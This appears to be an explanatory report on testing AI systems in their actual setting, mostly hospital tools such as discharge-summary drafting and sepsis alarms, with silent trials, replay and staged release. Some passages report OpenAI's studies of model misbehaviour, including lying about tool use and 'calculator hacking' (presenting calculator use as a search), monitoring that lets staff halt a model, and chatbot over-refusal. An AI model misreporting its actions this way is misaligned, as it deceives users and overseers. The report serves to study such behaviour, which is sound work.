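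The developer's own figures can be wrong or out of date too. OpenAI published the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on September 3 and revised Astra's results on a health benchmark on September 22 because it had misconfigured the test. OpenAI also warns in the card that its figures for older models may come from later versions than the ones first released, so a product name is not enough to identify a system.

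The hypothetical hospital records the exact model version, the provider, the instructions, the reasoning setting, the length limit and every field of the patient record that the model receives. It also sets aside 50 old records and runs the system on them now and after every change. The same model can write different drafts from the same record, so the hospital compares the number and kind of errors. Without these checks, it could test one system and use another, much as a wrong-blood-in-tube error leads a laboratory to test one patient's blood under another patient's name.

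### Building a set of local cases

If one discharge in 200 involves a blood thinner that doctors stopped and later restarted, a random test sample of 400 discharges would contain about two such cases. The hospital can instead test the system on discharges that are likely to reveal errors, just as makers of red cell screening panels choose cells that are likely to reveal an antibody.

Sanayei, Abdalla and colleagues (2022), in *The Challenge Dataset*, did this for software that looks for disease in chest X-rays. Their method has five steps:

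1. Define what the software is for at this site.
2. Choose the edge cases, which are uncommon, risky or clinically important.
3. Decide how many cases the set needs.
4. Collect them by hand from the site's own records.
5. Run the software on them and have experts examine its mistakes.

The researchers tested four classifiers, one from an outside developer and three trained on public data, on 410 local images. Sensitivity, the share of diseased cases that a classifier detects, was 20.7% lower than the developers had reported, and the gap was more than twice as large for critical and unusual findings. The experts' review also found individual failures that could have harmed patients, such as a missed pneumomediastinum, which is air trapped in the middle of the chest. Sanayei and colleagues put the minimum at about 400 cases, or 1% of the 40,000 that the site handles in a year.

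The invented hospital also collects 400 cases. Of these, 300 are ordinary discharges, and the staff choose the other 100 because something in them could mislead the model. These include patients with "MS" in their notes who moved between the two wards, patients whose blood thinner was stopped, and patients whose notes quote them in Spanish. Doctors check each draft against the full record rather than the old discharge summary, because the doctor who wrote the summary may also have made mistakes. At half an hour per draft, this takes 200 hours.

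The set contains so many difficult cases that its overall error rate is a poor estimate of the rate in an ordinary week. Suppose the system makes a serious error in six of the 300 ordinary cases (2%) and 20 of the 100 difficult ones (20%), or 6.5% of the whole set. If only 3% of the hospital's patients are difficult cases, the expected rate in use is 0.97 × 2% + 0.03 × 20%, or about 2.5%. The hospital can use the 2.5% to estimate how much correction work to expect. Because the rate for difficult cases is 20%, doctors should probably write the summaries for some patients themselves.

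A hand-picked set can only cover risks that someone thought of. Raji mentions red teaming as one way to widen it, in which a group of people deliberately tries to make the system fail. The hospital's pharmacists might be good at this.

### Running the system silently

In a silent trial, the system works on live cases, but the people making the decisions do not see its output. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* describes a silent trial at GOSH, a children's hospital, of a model that predicts how long heart patients will stay. For six months in 2024, the model made a prediction at each of 1,052 admissions. The hospital stored the predictions where clinicians could not see them, so the model could not influence how long patients stayed. It later compared the predictions with the actual stays.

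Live data can differ from test data in unplanned ways. *The silent trial*, a paper on silent testing, describes a model for kidney blockage in infants whose accuracy fell to the level of a coin toss, partly because the image format had changed. *DEPLOYR*, a framework for connecting custom models to medical records, notes that silent runs show whether the data connections work. Silent runs can also reveal that a test set relied on information that isn't available at the time of prediction.

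Both faults could occur at the invented hospital. The 400 test cases came from a database export that included the end date of each drug. The live connection omits the end dates, so the model now lists stopped drugs as current. The test cases also included laboratory results that arrived after the patients went home, but a live draft has to list those results as pending. A good result on the test cases would not have revealed either fault.

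*Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation*, a 2026 review of AI for choosing heart drugs, says a silent phase should measure, among other things, missing data, delays, results for different groups of patients, and how often patients fall outside the group the model was built for. The review also says the model must be locked, meaning nobody may change it during the trial. A delay of a few minutes could matter a great deal for the discharge summaries, since doctors often write them while the patient waits to leave.

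The hospital runs its silent trial for six weeks and collects about 2,300 drafts. Doctors write their summaries as usual, and reviewers compare a sample of the drafts with what the doctors wrote. Sometimes the hidden draft will be right and the doctor wrong, for example about an allergy. The hospital needs to decide beforehand who will tell the doctor, even though telling them makes the trial slightly less silent. The trial also takes up reviewers' time, requires technical work to connect the model to live records, and delays the release by six weeks.

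A silent trial cannot show whether the system helps anyone. *AI as an intervention* recommends measuring something close to the outcome that matters. Here that might be the accuracy of the drug list. Hospitals also disagree about what a silent trial involves. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* cites a 2026 review that found wide variation in terms and reporting and no formal guidance. If a vendor says its product has passed a silent trial, the hospital should ask how many patients the trial covered, who checked the results, and what they compared them with.

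### Replaying past cases

An organization can also run a new system on work that an older system or a person has already done. This is quicker than a silent trial and easy to repeat for each new version of the model. OpenAI does this with ChatGPT conversations. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) cites a 2025 account of this work, and OpenAI published a fuller method, called deployment simulation, in June 2026.

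Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe the procedure:

1. Take a random sample of recent user messages to the current model, each with the conversation that led up to it, and remove everything that came after.
2. Have the candidate model write the next reply.
3. Search the new replies automatically for kinds of misbehavior that nobody has seen before.
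4. Have a grading model count how often each known kind occurs. These rates are the forecast.
5. After release, apply the same graders to real conversations and compare.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, all from users who allow OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. For GPT-5.4, the researchers forecast the rates of 20 kinds of misbehavior, such as lying about tool use. The median forecast across releases was wrong by a factor of 1.5. If the true rate was 10 in 100,000, for example, the forecast might have been 15 in 100,000.

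Replay did best when behavior had changed a lot between models. In the 13 cases where a rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 and both methods could be compared, replay predicted the direction correctly 12 times, while OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts, also taken from real conversations, did so seven times. But for GPT-5.4, replay's predictions were more accurate in only 11 of the 20 categories than simply assuming that nothing would change, and on average they were no better by the measure the researchers had chosen in advance. I don't think this is a reason to skip replay, because nobody knows before a release which rates will change.

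The worst forecast concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator and presents this as a search. Replay predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times higher. To find the cause, Williams and colleagues replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. Because the model and conversations matched real use, any remaining difference came from the test setup. Such differences explained most of the large errors, probably because the researchers had run the model through different software from the live service. With a perfect copy of the live setup, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold.

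The invented hospital can use this check by replaying some cases from its silent trial and comparing the results with the drafts that the live system produced at the time. If the replayed drafts have correct drug lists and the live ones do not, the replay is using data that the live system never receives.

Replay is harder when a model acts through tools, because a test must not send real emails or change real files. For coding agents, OpenAI had a second language model imitate the tools' responses, then had another model try to tell real sessions from simulated ones. At first, that model mistook the simulated session for the real one only 11.6% of the time. The rate rose to 49.5%, about the same as guessing, once the imitator could consult the original session, a copy of the code from that date, past tool responses and read-only connections. OpenAI later used a simulation of more than 54,000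 internal coding tasks to compare GPT-6 Astra with its predecessor, and Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misbehavior. The hospital's equivalent would be a read-only copy of each record as it stood when the doctor began to write.

Outsiders rarely have such data. Sheahan and Carroll tested a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024 as a substitute. Forecasts based on it were useful for ordinary chat but much worse for misbehavior involving tools and longer tasks. For discharge summaries, the hospital is better placed than the developer because it has thousands of past cases, while the developer may have none.

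The hospital can generate 5,000 drafts overnight, but checking them at half an hour each would take 2,500 hours. So a second model grades them all, and doctors check the drafts it flags and a random sample of the rest. The sample is necessary because the second model may miss the same errors that the first one makes. Replay also misses rare failures, and OpenAI does not expect its own version to measure anything that happens less than once in 200,000 messages.

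### Trying it with doctors and patients

Silent trials and replays leave out the doctor who reads the draft. The review of AI for heart drugs recommends following them with studies of how often clinicians override the system and whether they trust it too readily, a tendency known as automation bias.

That tendency can outweigh the benefit of a better model. Suppose 4% of drafts contain a serious error and doctors correct three quarters of them, so 1% of patients go home with a wrong summary. A new model makes serious errors in only 2% of drafts, but its drafts look so reliable that doctors correct just 40% of the errors, and the share of wrong summaries rises to 1.2%.

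The invented hospital measures this in practice sessions. Twelve doctors edit draft summaries, some with planted errors, at the end of a normal shift and with the usual interruptions. The drafts are for past patients because planting errors in the summaries of current patients would be dangerous. The doctors then use the system with current patients on one ward, where a pharmacist checks every signed summary before the patient leaves. Spanish-speaking patients receive their copy in Spanish, and a nurse asks them to explain in their own words which drugs they will take.

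Using the model on the ward can also change its input. Once doctors know that a model will write the summary, they may keep shorter notes during the stay, giving the model less information. No test on past records could show this, because the doctors who wrote those notes did not expect a model to read them.

To learn whether the system is better than the old way of working, the hospital needs a comparison. *DEPLOYR* describes one for systems that raise an alert only above a certain level of risk. Patients just above and just below that level are nearly alike, so a difference in their outcomes probably comes from the alert. A drafting system has no such level, so the hospital could instead decide at random which discharges get a draft, and compare the errors in the signed summaries and the time doctors spent on them. This is the most demanding step so far, because it takes up clinical staff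 and exposes real patients to the system.

### Releasing in stages

The last step is to expand the system's use gradually, with a rule for when to stop. OpenAI did something similar inside the company with GPT-6 Astra. The model had to pass alignment tests before any staff could use it, and a period of restricted use followed before more staff could use it as a coding agent. Monitoring software alerted people who could halt the model's work.

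OpenAI made such a stop when it paused the internal release of a new model after several incidents, according to its account of models that work on long tasks. The company turned the failures into new tests and found that models that did better on them also behaved more safely in use. A failure that was not caught in any earlier step can thus become part of the case set for the next version.

The invented hospital writes its plan before the first live draft:

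| Stage | Where | Extra check |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | One ward, first 100 drafts | A pharmacist reads every signed summary |
| 2 | Four wards, next 1,000 drafts | A pharmacist reads one in five, and all with blood thinners |
| 3 | Whole hospital | A monthly random sample |

If a draft causes a wrong drug or dose to reach a patient, the system goes back to the previous stage, or is switched off if it is in stage 1. It also stops if four or more of the first 100 drafts contain a serious error. If the true error rate is 1%, this second rule would stop the system by chance about 2% of the time. If the true rate is 5%, it would stop the system about 74% of the time. About one in four such systems would still reach the next stage, so the extra checks continue there.

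The plan authorizes the chief pharmacist to switch the system off without asking anyone's permission. Doctors must still be able to write summaries unaided, or the hospital will be reluctant to switch it off. Setting the limits in advance also matters, because after months of work and a signed contract, the hospital could easily explain away a fourth serious error.

Testing continues after full release, because the provider may update the model, a ward may adopt a new abbreviation, or the record software may change. After any of these changes, the hospital reruns its 50 reference records and its difficult cases, and returns to an earlier stage if the results are worse. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* found little direct evidence of how health organizations actually monitor, adapt and retire their models, so a hospital planning for this has few examples to copy.

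## What have tests in the actual setting found?

Local tests have exposed large faults in AI systems that looked good on earlier evidence. One hospital alarm missed two thirds of the patients it should have flagged. Local tests have also confirmed that other systems work, one of them at 45 hospitals. Most of the published results come from medicine, because hospital records let researchers compare a prediction with what later happened to the patient.

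### A sepsis alarm at the University of Michigan

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs, and early treatment can save the patient. Epic Systems, whose software 56% of US hospitals and health systems use, developed a model that rates each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes and can alert staff. Hundreds of hospitals had adopted the model when researchers at the University of Michigan tested it on 38,455 hospitalizations at their own institution from 2018 and 2019. They published the results in 2021.

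Such a model is usually measured by its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the chance that a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis scores higher than a randomly chosen patient who does not. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, but the researchers found 0.63.

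The model raised an alert in 6,971 hospitalizations, or 18% of the total. It missed 1,709 (67%) of the 2,552 patients with sepsis. Only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis, so staff would have had to examine eight of them to find one case. Doctors had already given antibiotics in time to most of the 843 patients with sepsis it did catch. It flagged only 183 patients with sepsis whose antibiotics were late, so it added to ordinary care in about 7% of sepsis cases.

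Some of the drop in AUROC came from differences in method rather than from the new hospital. Epic had used billing codes to identify sepsis, and had dated its onset to when a clinician ordered treatment or tests. The Michigan team used a definition closer to the one US health agencies use, and ignored scores from after a clinician had stepped in. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but answered a different question. Jercich reports in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that Epic disputed the study.

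I think the stricter question is the right one for a hospital, since an alarm that sounds after the doctor has ordered antibiotics comes too late to help. But a hospital that knew how Epic had defined sepsis could have suspected this part of the problem without running a test.

Results at other hospitals varied widely. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) cites outside evaluations of the original model with AUROCs from 0.47 to 0.83. The lowest is slightly worse than guessing, and the highest equals the best figure Epic reported.

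### The revised model at four health systems

Epic released a new version in 2022, which a hospital can adjust using data on its own past patients. By August 2025, 95 organizations with 731 hospitals were using it. Epic reported AUROCs of 0.83 to 0.86 at three sites. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, then followed 227,091 patient visits at four US health systems, each of which had adjusted the model before switching it on:

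| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visits | 32,642 | 36,211 | 54,420 | 103,818 |
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Alert threshold that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Flagged patients who had sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases excluded because the model had no usable score yet | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

The AUROC was 0.01 below Epic's range at one health system, within it at another and above it at two. The new version also did better at all four than the original, whose AUROC there ranged from 0.65 to 0.84. On this measure, the developer's evidence predicted performance at these health systems well.

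However, the AUROC only shows how well the model ranks patients. A hospital must also choose the score that triggers an alert, and the right score differed greatly between health systems. Michigan would have caught fewer than 60% of cases with Emory's threshold of 37, and Emory would have had more false alarms with Michigan's threshold of 14. Each health system ran its own adjusted copy of the model, which may explain some of the difference and is another reason to set the threshold using local patients after the adjustment.

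The last row of the table shows a fault that depends on the hospital's laboratory. During a patient's first hour, the model cannot give a reliable score without a complete blood count. At Michigan, 30% of patients with sepsis met the criteria within that hour and had no blood count yet, so Wong and colleagues left them out. Counting them as missed lowers the share of Michigan's sepsis cases that the alarm caught from 60% to about 42%. The same calculation gives 54% at Emory. Like the Jka antigen, the need for an early blood count does much more harm in some places than in others.

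Because sepsis is rare, even a model with a high AUROC can raise many false alarms. Of every 10,000 MetroHealth visits in the study, about 180 involved sepsis, and the alarm caught 108 of these. It also flagged about 4% of the other 9,820 visits, producing nearly 400 false alarms. At Michigan, 13% of the patients flagged by the new version had sepsis, hardly more than the original model's 12%, although the new version caught a larger share of the cases counted.

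The results may also be too favorable because the alarm was in use during the study. The study counted a patient as having sepsis only if a doctor had ordered a laboratory culture and antibiotics. An alert can prompt a doctor to order both, so a false alarm could count as a correct one. Wong and colleagues acknowledge this risk but point out that sepsis rates did not change after the switch and that all four health systems had already been using alerts from the original model.

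### Two silent tests of the same model

Tuttle and colleagues avoided that problem at Tufts Medicine, a group of three hospitals near Boston, by using data from a period when the model ran silently. They tested the version without local adjustment on 31,951 hospitalizations in 2024 and found an AUROC of 0.86, at the top of Epic's range. At the threshold Epic recommended for a first evaluation, the model caught 62% of cases and raised about six false alarms for each true one.

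The researchers then calculated the AUROC in another way. The usual method takes one score per patient. For a patient with sepsis, Tuttle and colleagues used the highest score in the eight hours before it began. For everyone else, they used the highest score of the whole stay. This requires knowing in advance who will get sepsis and when. Patients without sepsis also tended to go home within hours, which left little time for a false alarm.

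A doctor on the ward does not have that knowledge. So the researchers went through each stay hour by hour, took the highest score from the past two hours, and checked whether sepsis followed within the next eight hours. The average AUROC fell to 0.62, with 24 false alarms for each true one. Both calculations used the same model, patients and hospitals. A hospital could therefore get 0.86 in a local test and still find that the alarm performs worse than expected in use.

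Many hospitals mute repeat alerts so that staff keep paying attention to alerts. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated muting for eight hours after each alert, the AUROC fell further, to 0.53. An early false alarm could mute a later, correct one. Wong and colleagues recommend muting because it greatly reduced the number of alerts in their simulation. Muting can reduce both the number of alerts and the AUROC, so a hospital that plans to mute alerts should include its muting rule in the test.

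The largest silent test covered 198,494 visits to the nine hospitals of Mass General Brigham, also in the Boston area. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, ran it before the health system considered using the model with patients. They had trained the model on about 250,000 earlier visits to the same hospitals, and they scored its predictions against three definitions of sepsis:

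| Definition | Main use | Sepsis cases | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 | Clinical research | 5,832 | 0.89 |
| SEP-1 | Reports on hospital quality | 2,366 | 0.94 |
| Adult Sepsis Event | Public health statistics | 3,881 | 0.85 |

Changing only the definition moved the AUROC by 0.09, almost as much as the 0.10 gap between the best and worst of the four health systems in the study by Wong and colleagues. A developer's figure may therefore differ from a local one partly because the two counted different things.

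The mix of patients also affects the results. About two thirds of the visits at Mass General Brigham were to an emergency department and ended without admission, and few of those patients had sepsis. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, the AUROC was 0.75 under the Sepsis-3 definition, compared with 0.89 for all patients. This may help explain why MetroHealth and Emory, where half of the visits lasted about five hours or less, had higher figures than Michigan and Oregon, where stays were longer. A hospital that wants an alarm mainly for its wards should test it on ward patients, because the alarm can perform poorly there even when its overall figure is high.

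### A model that held up at 45 hospitals

S-PATH predicts which surgical patients will need a transfusion, so that a hospital can decide whose blood to type and screen before the operation. Hospitals usually decide this with a schedule based only on the type of operation, but S-PATH also uses information about the patient.

AABB's *Machine Learning Model May Reduce Unnecessary Type-and-Screen Orders in Surgery* (2025) summarizes a test of the S-PATH model by researchers at Washington University on more than 3.2 million operations at 45 US hospitals. S-PATH had a median AUROC of 0.929, compared with 0.857 for the schedule. It recommended a type and screen for 32.5% of patients instead of 51.6%, with a sensitivity of 96%. It achieved these results at both academic and community hospitals without being retrained for each site.

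One likely reason is that S-PATH's inputs include how often patients at that hospital have needed blood during each kind of operation. In that respect it resembles a virtual crossmatch. The model also needs only 20 inputs, all practical to extract from a hospital's records, so local differences have fewer ways to cause errors.

S-PATH's results varied more at hospitals that perform few operations. The researchers suspect that these hospitals have different habits and less access to blood. They still recommend that hospitals, especially small ones, test S-PATH locally before using it. Although the median result across the 45 hospitals was 0.929, results could have been poor at a few of them.

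*Hyper-inflammation and immunosuppression*, a review of sepsis treatment, reports that a model called Sepsis Watch also performed strongly in several health systems, but describes such results as uncommon.

### A fault that the team could repair

The model for kidney blockage in infants, which had fallen from an AUROC of 0.90 to 0.50 in its silent trial, later recovered. The team found that the image format had changed and that the new patients also differed in age and in which kidney was blocked. *The silent trial* reports that after the team addressed these differences, the AUROC was between 0.85 and 0.91 in two further sets of silent trial data.

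This is one of the clearest cases in which a local test changed a system before clinicians used it. A buyer would have needed both figures, because the 0.50 alone might have led them to reject a model that needed a few corrections, and the 0.90 alone might have led them to put a useless model into service. The team also found a problem that accuracy figures do not measure. Patients did not know enough about how the model would contribute to their care, and the team used this finding to design what users see on the screen.

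### Singapore's pilot

Many newer AI applications use language models to produce text, and there is often no single right answer to compare that text with. The largest organized attempt to test such applications in their own settings is Singapore's Global AI Assurance Pilot, which began in February 2025. AI Verify Foundation's *Assurance Pilot Main Report* (2025) describes how the foundation, a nonprofit that belongs to a Singapore government agency, brought 16 outside testing firms together with 17 organizations that had built or deployed an application. The applications included a hospital tool that summarizes medical reports, an airport chatbot and a program that writes emails for bankers to send to clients.

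The testers rarely used standard benchmarks, except to check for offensive or unsafe content. A benchmark could not show whether a chatbot gave correct answers from a company's own documents. The most common concern was inaccurate or incomplete output, which testers examined in 15 of the 17 applications. Other concerns were specific to one place. The maker of a customer service chatbot for Malaysian clients worried about answers that might offend religious, cultural or racial sensitivities there.

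The measures also had to fit the application. Testers of the airport chatbot counted how often it refused questions it should have answered. For a tool that helps banks investigate money laundering, the testing firm Resaro altered 100 ordinary queries, for instance by inserting errors into the numbers, to see whether the tool would still work.

None of the participants had suitable test data at hand, and most had few past cases, so people and AI models had to write realistic and unusual examples. Checking only the final answer was sometimes not enough, because a wrong answer could come from the search step that found the documents or from the model that read them. Most testers used a second language model to grade some of the answers but found that people had to check its grades.

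The pilot cannot provide a failure rate, because the organizers chose not to see the test results. It also provides little evidence about release decisions, since 16 of the 17 applications were already in use, some with a limited group of users. The participants volunteered, and organizations that agree to outside testing may be more careful than most. The program has continued since July 2025 as the Global AI Assurance Sandbox, according to OECD's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2026).

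Image models used outside medicine also have problems in new settings. *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (Cioppa, Blua and colleagues, 2026) reviews models that find damaged buildings in satellite images after a disaster, and concludes that they still have difficulty with disasters and regions not in their training data. As with sepsis, researchers disagree about what to count. Some datasets have a category for "possibly damaged" buildings and others do not, so scores from different datasets are not directly comparable.

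### How often does a local test find something new?

The studies with comparable figures give a mixed picture:

| System | Earlier evidence | Result in the new setting | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epic's original sepsis model | AUROC 0.76–0.83 | 0.63 in 38,455 hospitalizations | Fell by 0.13 to 0.20 |
| Epic's revised model, four health systems | AUROC 0.83–0.86 | 0.82–0.92 in 227,091 visits | From 0.01 below the range to 0.06 above it |
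| Epic's revised model, Tufts | AUROC 0.83–0.86 | 0.86 in 31,951 hospitalizations | Held |
| Epic's revised model, Mass General Brigham | AUROC 0.83–0.86 | 0.89 in 198,494 visits (Sepsis-3) | Rose by 0.03 above the range |
| Kidney blockage model | AUROC 0.90 | 0.50, then 0.85–0.91 after corrections | Fell by 0.40, then mostly recovered |
| Four chest X-ray classifiers (Sanayei and colleagues) | Developers' sensitivity | 20.7% lower on 410 images, many chosen to be difficult | Fell |
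| S-PATH | AUROC 0.857 for the usual schedule | Median 0.929 in over 3.2 million operations | Beat the schedule |

Three of these five products, counting the X-ray classifiers as one, did much worse in their first local test. In the McMaster study, by contrast, the crossmatch found a real antibody after a negative screen in about 1 in 90 patients. Even if only 1 in 20 AI deployments had a serious local fault, local testing would find a problem more than four times as often as the crossmatch did.

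But "three in five" can't be used to estimate what an ordinary buyer would find, because it covers only AI studies that somebody chose to carry out and publish. The McMaster researchers, by contrast, followed thousands of patients at their own hospitals whether or not anything went wrong. Hospitals have more reason to write a paper when a famous product fails than when they find what they expected. Wong and colleagues note that hospitals commonly adopt sepsis tools without doing their own checks, so many faults may also go unseen.

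Selection can also make results look better than they are, because a company whose product fails a private test has a reason not to disclose it. Han, Acosta and colleagues, in *Randomised controlled trials evaluating artificial intelligence in clinical practice*, found that 70 of 86 trials (81%) reported success on their main measure. Most were single-center trials, so they do not show whether the same product would have succeeded elsewhere.

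Silent trials vary widely, as Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) describes, so it is hard for reviews to combine their results into one failure rate. *Artificial intelligence in context* (McCradden, London and colleagues, 2025) calls the lack of local evidence on performance, fairness and safety a major gap in knowledge.

The yield also depends on what counts as a finding, as it does for the crossmatch. None of the six evaluations of Epic's revised model found an AUROC more than 0.01 below the developer's range. But all four health systems studied by Wong and colleagues needed a threshold different from 25, the starting point Epic recommended at Tufts. This product's yield is therefore 0% if only a large loss of accuracy counts as a finding, and 100% if needing a different threshold counts. The 0% is also weak evidence, because even if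 the six health systems were a random sample, the true rate of large losses could be as high as 39%.

How much a local test finds also depends on the quality of the earlier evidence, as it does with the crossmatch. Michigan's test of the original sepsis model found so much partly because Epic had based its figures on billing codes. Local tests should find less if developers' evidence improves, and the results for the revised model fit that pattern.

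Few studies follow a finding through to a decision, though the kidney model's case can be followed that far. Researchers at Michigan published the poor results in 2021, but the hospital there kept using the original model for its alerts until late 2024, when it switched to the revised one. More than 100 organizations were still using the original in August 2025. Epic addressed several of the criticisms in the revised version, so the early tests may have helped patients at hospitals that never ran their own.

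There is even less evidence that local tests prevent harm. Wong and colleagues did not design their study to measure deaths or other outcomes. If the system misses a case of sepsis, the patient is harmed only if the staff miss it too. To measure how much harm local tests prevent, researchers would have to count the patients harmed at hospitals that tested a system before using it and at similar hospitals that did not.

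## What can a pass or a failure in a deployment test prove?

A crossmatch checks whether one bag of blood is compatible with one patient, using cells from that bag. A deployment test is used to predict how a system will handle thousands of future cases, which differ from one another and may change after the test, so even a well-run local test proves less than it may seem to.

### A few drops and a few hundred cases

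A unit of red cells comes from a single donor, whose genes determine which antigens the cells carry. A few drops therefore have the same antigens as the rest of the unit, so a technician who crossmatched ten more drops would learn almost nothing new.

A system can, however, write 100 good discharge summaries and get the next one badly wrong, so the hypothetical hospital has to decide how many cases without a failure are enough.

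Suppose that a system fails in a share p of cases. The chance that it handles one randomly chosen case correctly is 1 − p, and the chance that it handles n independent cases correctly is (1 − p)ⁿ. To exclude a failure rate of p with 95% confidence, the hospital needs enough cases that a system this bad would get through all of them only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

For a failure rate of 1%, the formula gives 298.1, so the hospital needs 299 cases. For small rates, 3 divided by p is a close approximation. The last column of the table applies each rate to the hospital's 20,000 discharges a year:

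| Failure rate to exclude | Cases needed, all without a failure | Failures per year at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 1,000 |
| 1% | 299 | 200 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 20 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 2 |

A run of 299 cases without a failure is therefore consistent with almost 200 bad summaries a year. Excluding a rate of 0.1% would take doctors about 1,500 hours of checking drafts, at half an hour each. Excluding a rate of 0.01% would take more discharges than the hospital has in a year.

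The 95% means that a system with a 1% failure rate would pass such a test one time in 20. A hospital that tested 20 systems of this quality could expect one of them to pass. The 95% is not the chance that the system is good enough.

If the system fails once, the hospital needs 473 cases instead of 299 to rule out a failure rate of 1%. The hospital may prefer to correct the fault and start again, but then it needs new cases, because the old ones would show only that the correction works on the cases that prompted it.

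The formula also assumes that the cases are independent and representative, and in practice they may be neither. Suppose a clinic tests a system on 300 messages, ten from each of 30 patients. If the system misunderstands one message from a patient, it will probably misunderstand others by the same person. With a correlation of 0.5 between messages from the same patient, the 300 messages contain about as much information as 55 independent ones. If the clinic found no failures, it could then rule out only failure rates above about 5%.

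A random sample can also miss a whole group of patients. At the invented hospital, one patient in 200 restarted a blood thinner, and a random sample of 299 discharges has a 22% chance of including none of them. The system could get all of these patients wrong, about 100 a year, and still pass more than one test in five.

Testers also have to decide what counts as a case. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) explains that a model that works for a long time has more opportunities to take unwanted actions. If each step has a 0.1% chance of going wrong, a ten-step task has about a 1% chance of going wrong and a 500-step task about 39%. Passing a test on short tasks would be poor evidence for long ones, even if the model, tools and users were the same.

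A sample of ordinary cases is likely to miss very rare failures. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations. A replay of 1 million conversations would have only about a 10% chance of including it. They suggest sampling more heavily from the conversations where misbehavior is likely, then correcting the estimate for the uneven sampling. This helps only if evaluators know roughly which conversations those are.

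Self-driving cars pose the same problem on a larger scale. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) cites a calculation that it takes hundreds of millions of miles to show a difference in the rate of severe crashes. The formula gives a similar answer. Ruling out a rate of one death per 100 million miles takes about 300 million miles without a death.

If the system lists a stopped blood thinner as current, and does so again when the hospital repeats the case, the hospital knows that the fault exists but not how common it is. One failure in 300 random cases is consistent with a true failure rate anywhere from about 1 in 12,000 to 1 in 54.

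### How many alarms are real?

Some failures in a test are false alarms. A reviewer may mark a correct drug list as wrong because the pharmacist's list was out of date, or a replay may leave out data that the live system would receive. How far the hospital should trust an alarm depends on three numbers:

- q, the share of deployments that have a real problem after they have passed the general tests
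- s, the test's sensitivity, which is the share of real problems it detects
- f, its false-alarm rate, which is the share of sound deployments in which it raises an alarm

Real alarms make up qs of all deployments, and false alarms make up (1 − q)f. The share of alarms that are real is therefore

qs / (qs + (1 − q)f)

An old estimate is that screening misses a significant antibody in about one in 17,000 patients. If the crossmatch caught every one of these and had a false-alarm rate of only 1%, it would find one real problem among 17,000 patients and raise about 170 false alarms. Only about 0.6% of its alarms would be real.

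Now suppose, using invented values, that 20% of AI deployments have a real problem after general testing, and that a local test detects 80% of them with a false-alarm rate of 5%. Among 100 deployments, the test would raise 16 real alarms and four false ones, so 80% of its alarms would be real. The local test has a lower detection rate and a higher false-alarm rate than the crossmatch in the first example, but its alarms are far more likely to be real because problems are much more common.

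The formula also shows what happens when general tests improve. In the next table, the local test stays the same (s = 80%, f = 5%), and only the share of problems left for it to find changes:

| Deployments with a real problem before the local test | Share of alarms that are real | Deployments with a real problem after a pass |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 94% | 17% |
| 20% | 80% | 5% |
| 2% | 25% | 0.4% |

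Blood banks are beyond the bottom row, because typing and screening leave so little for the crossmatch to find. A hospital that buys an untried system based on an exam score may be near the top. If ten similar hospitals have already tested the same system and published good results, the hospital is probably closer to the bottom, and most alarms in its own test may be false.

The problems a test misses matter as much as the alarms it raises. The last column shows that, in the top row, about one in six systems that pass still has a real problem. So a pass is least reassuring where earlier evidence is weakest, which is also where a hospital has the most reason to run the test.

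A test can still be useful when few of its alarms are real, because people can check an alarm before they act on it. Suppose that deployments in the bottom row that fail the test get a second, independent check with the same sensitivity and false-alarm rate. Of the deployments that fail both, 84% have a real problem. But the two checks together catch only 64% of all problems, since each misses a fifth of the problems that reach it. A pharmacist who reads the draft that caused the alarm may do better than this second check, because the text often shows what went wrong.

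A hospital needs data on s and f to apply the formula to its own test. The McMaster researchers could estimate the crossmatch's false alarms because they ran it after the transfusion and then followed the patients. Hospitals could collect similar data for AI without endangering anyone by running a silent trial after every small test, whatever the result, and counting how often the small test had been right.

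### No single reaction to look for

The crossmatch reproduces the first step of the harm, in which the patient's antibodies bind to the donor's cells. If they bind in the tube, they can also bind in the body. Binding does not always lead to hemolysis, as the McMaster study found, so the test predicts harm imperfectly. But a laboratory that sees no binding has evidence that the patient has no detectable antibodies that bind to the donor's cells, including any that nobody has named.

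A discharge summary can harm a patient if its drug list includes a stopped medicine, the model misreads an abbreviation, the draft arrives too late or a doctor signs it without reading it. Deployment testing has no reagent that reveals all of these faults at once, so each needs its own measure, and a pass covers only the faults the testers measured.

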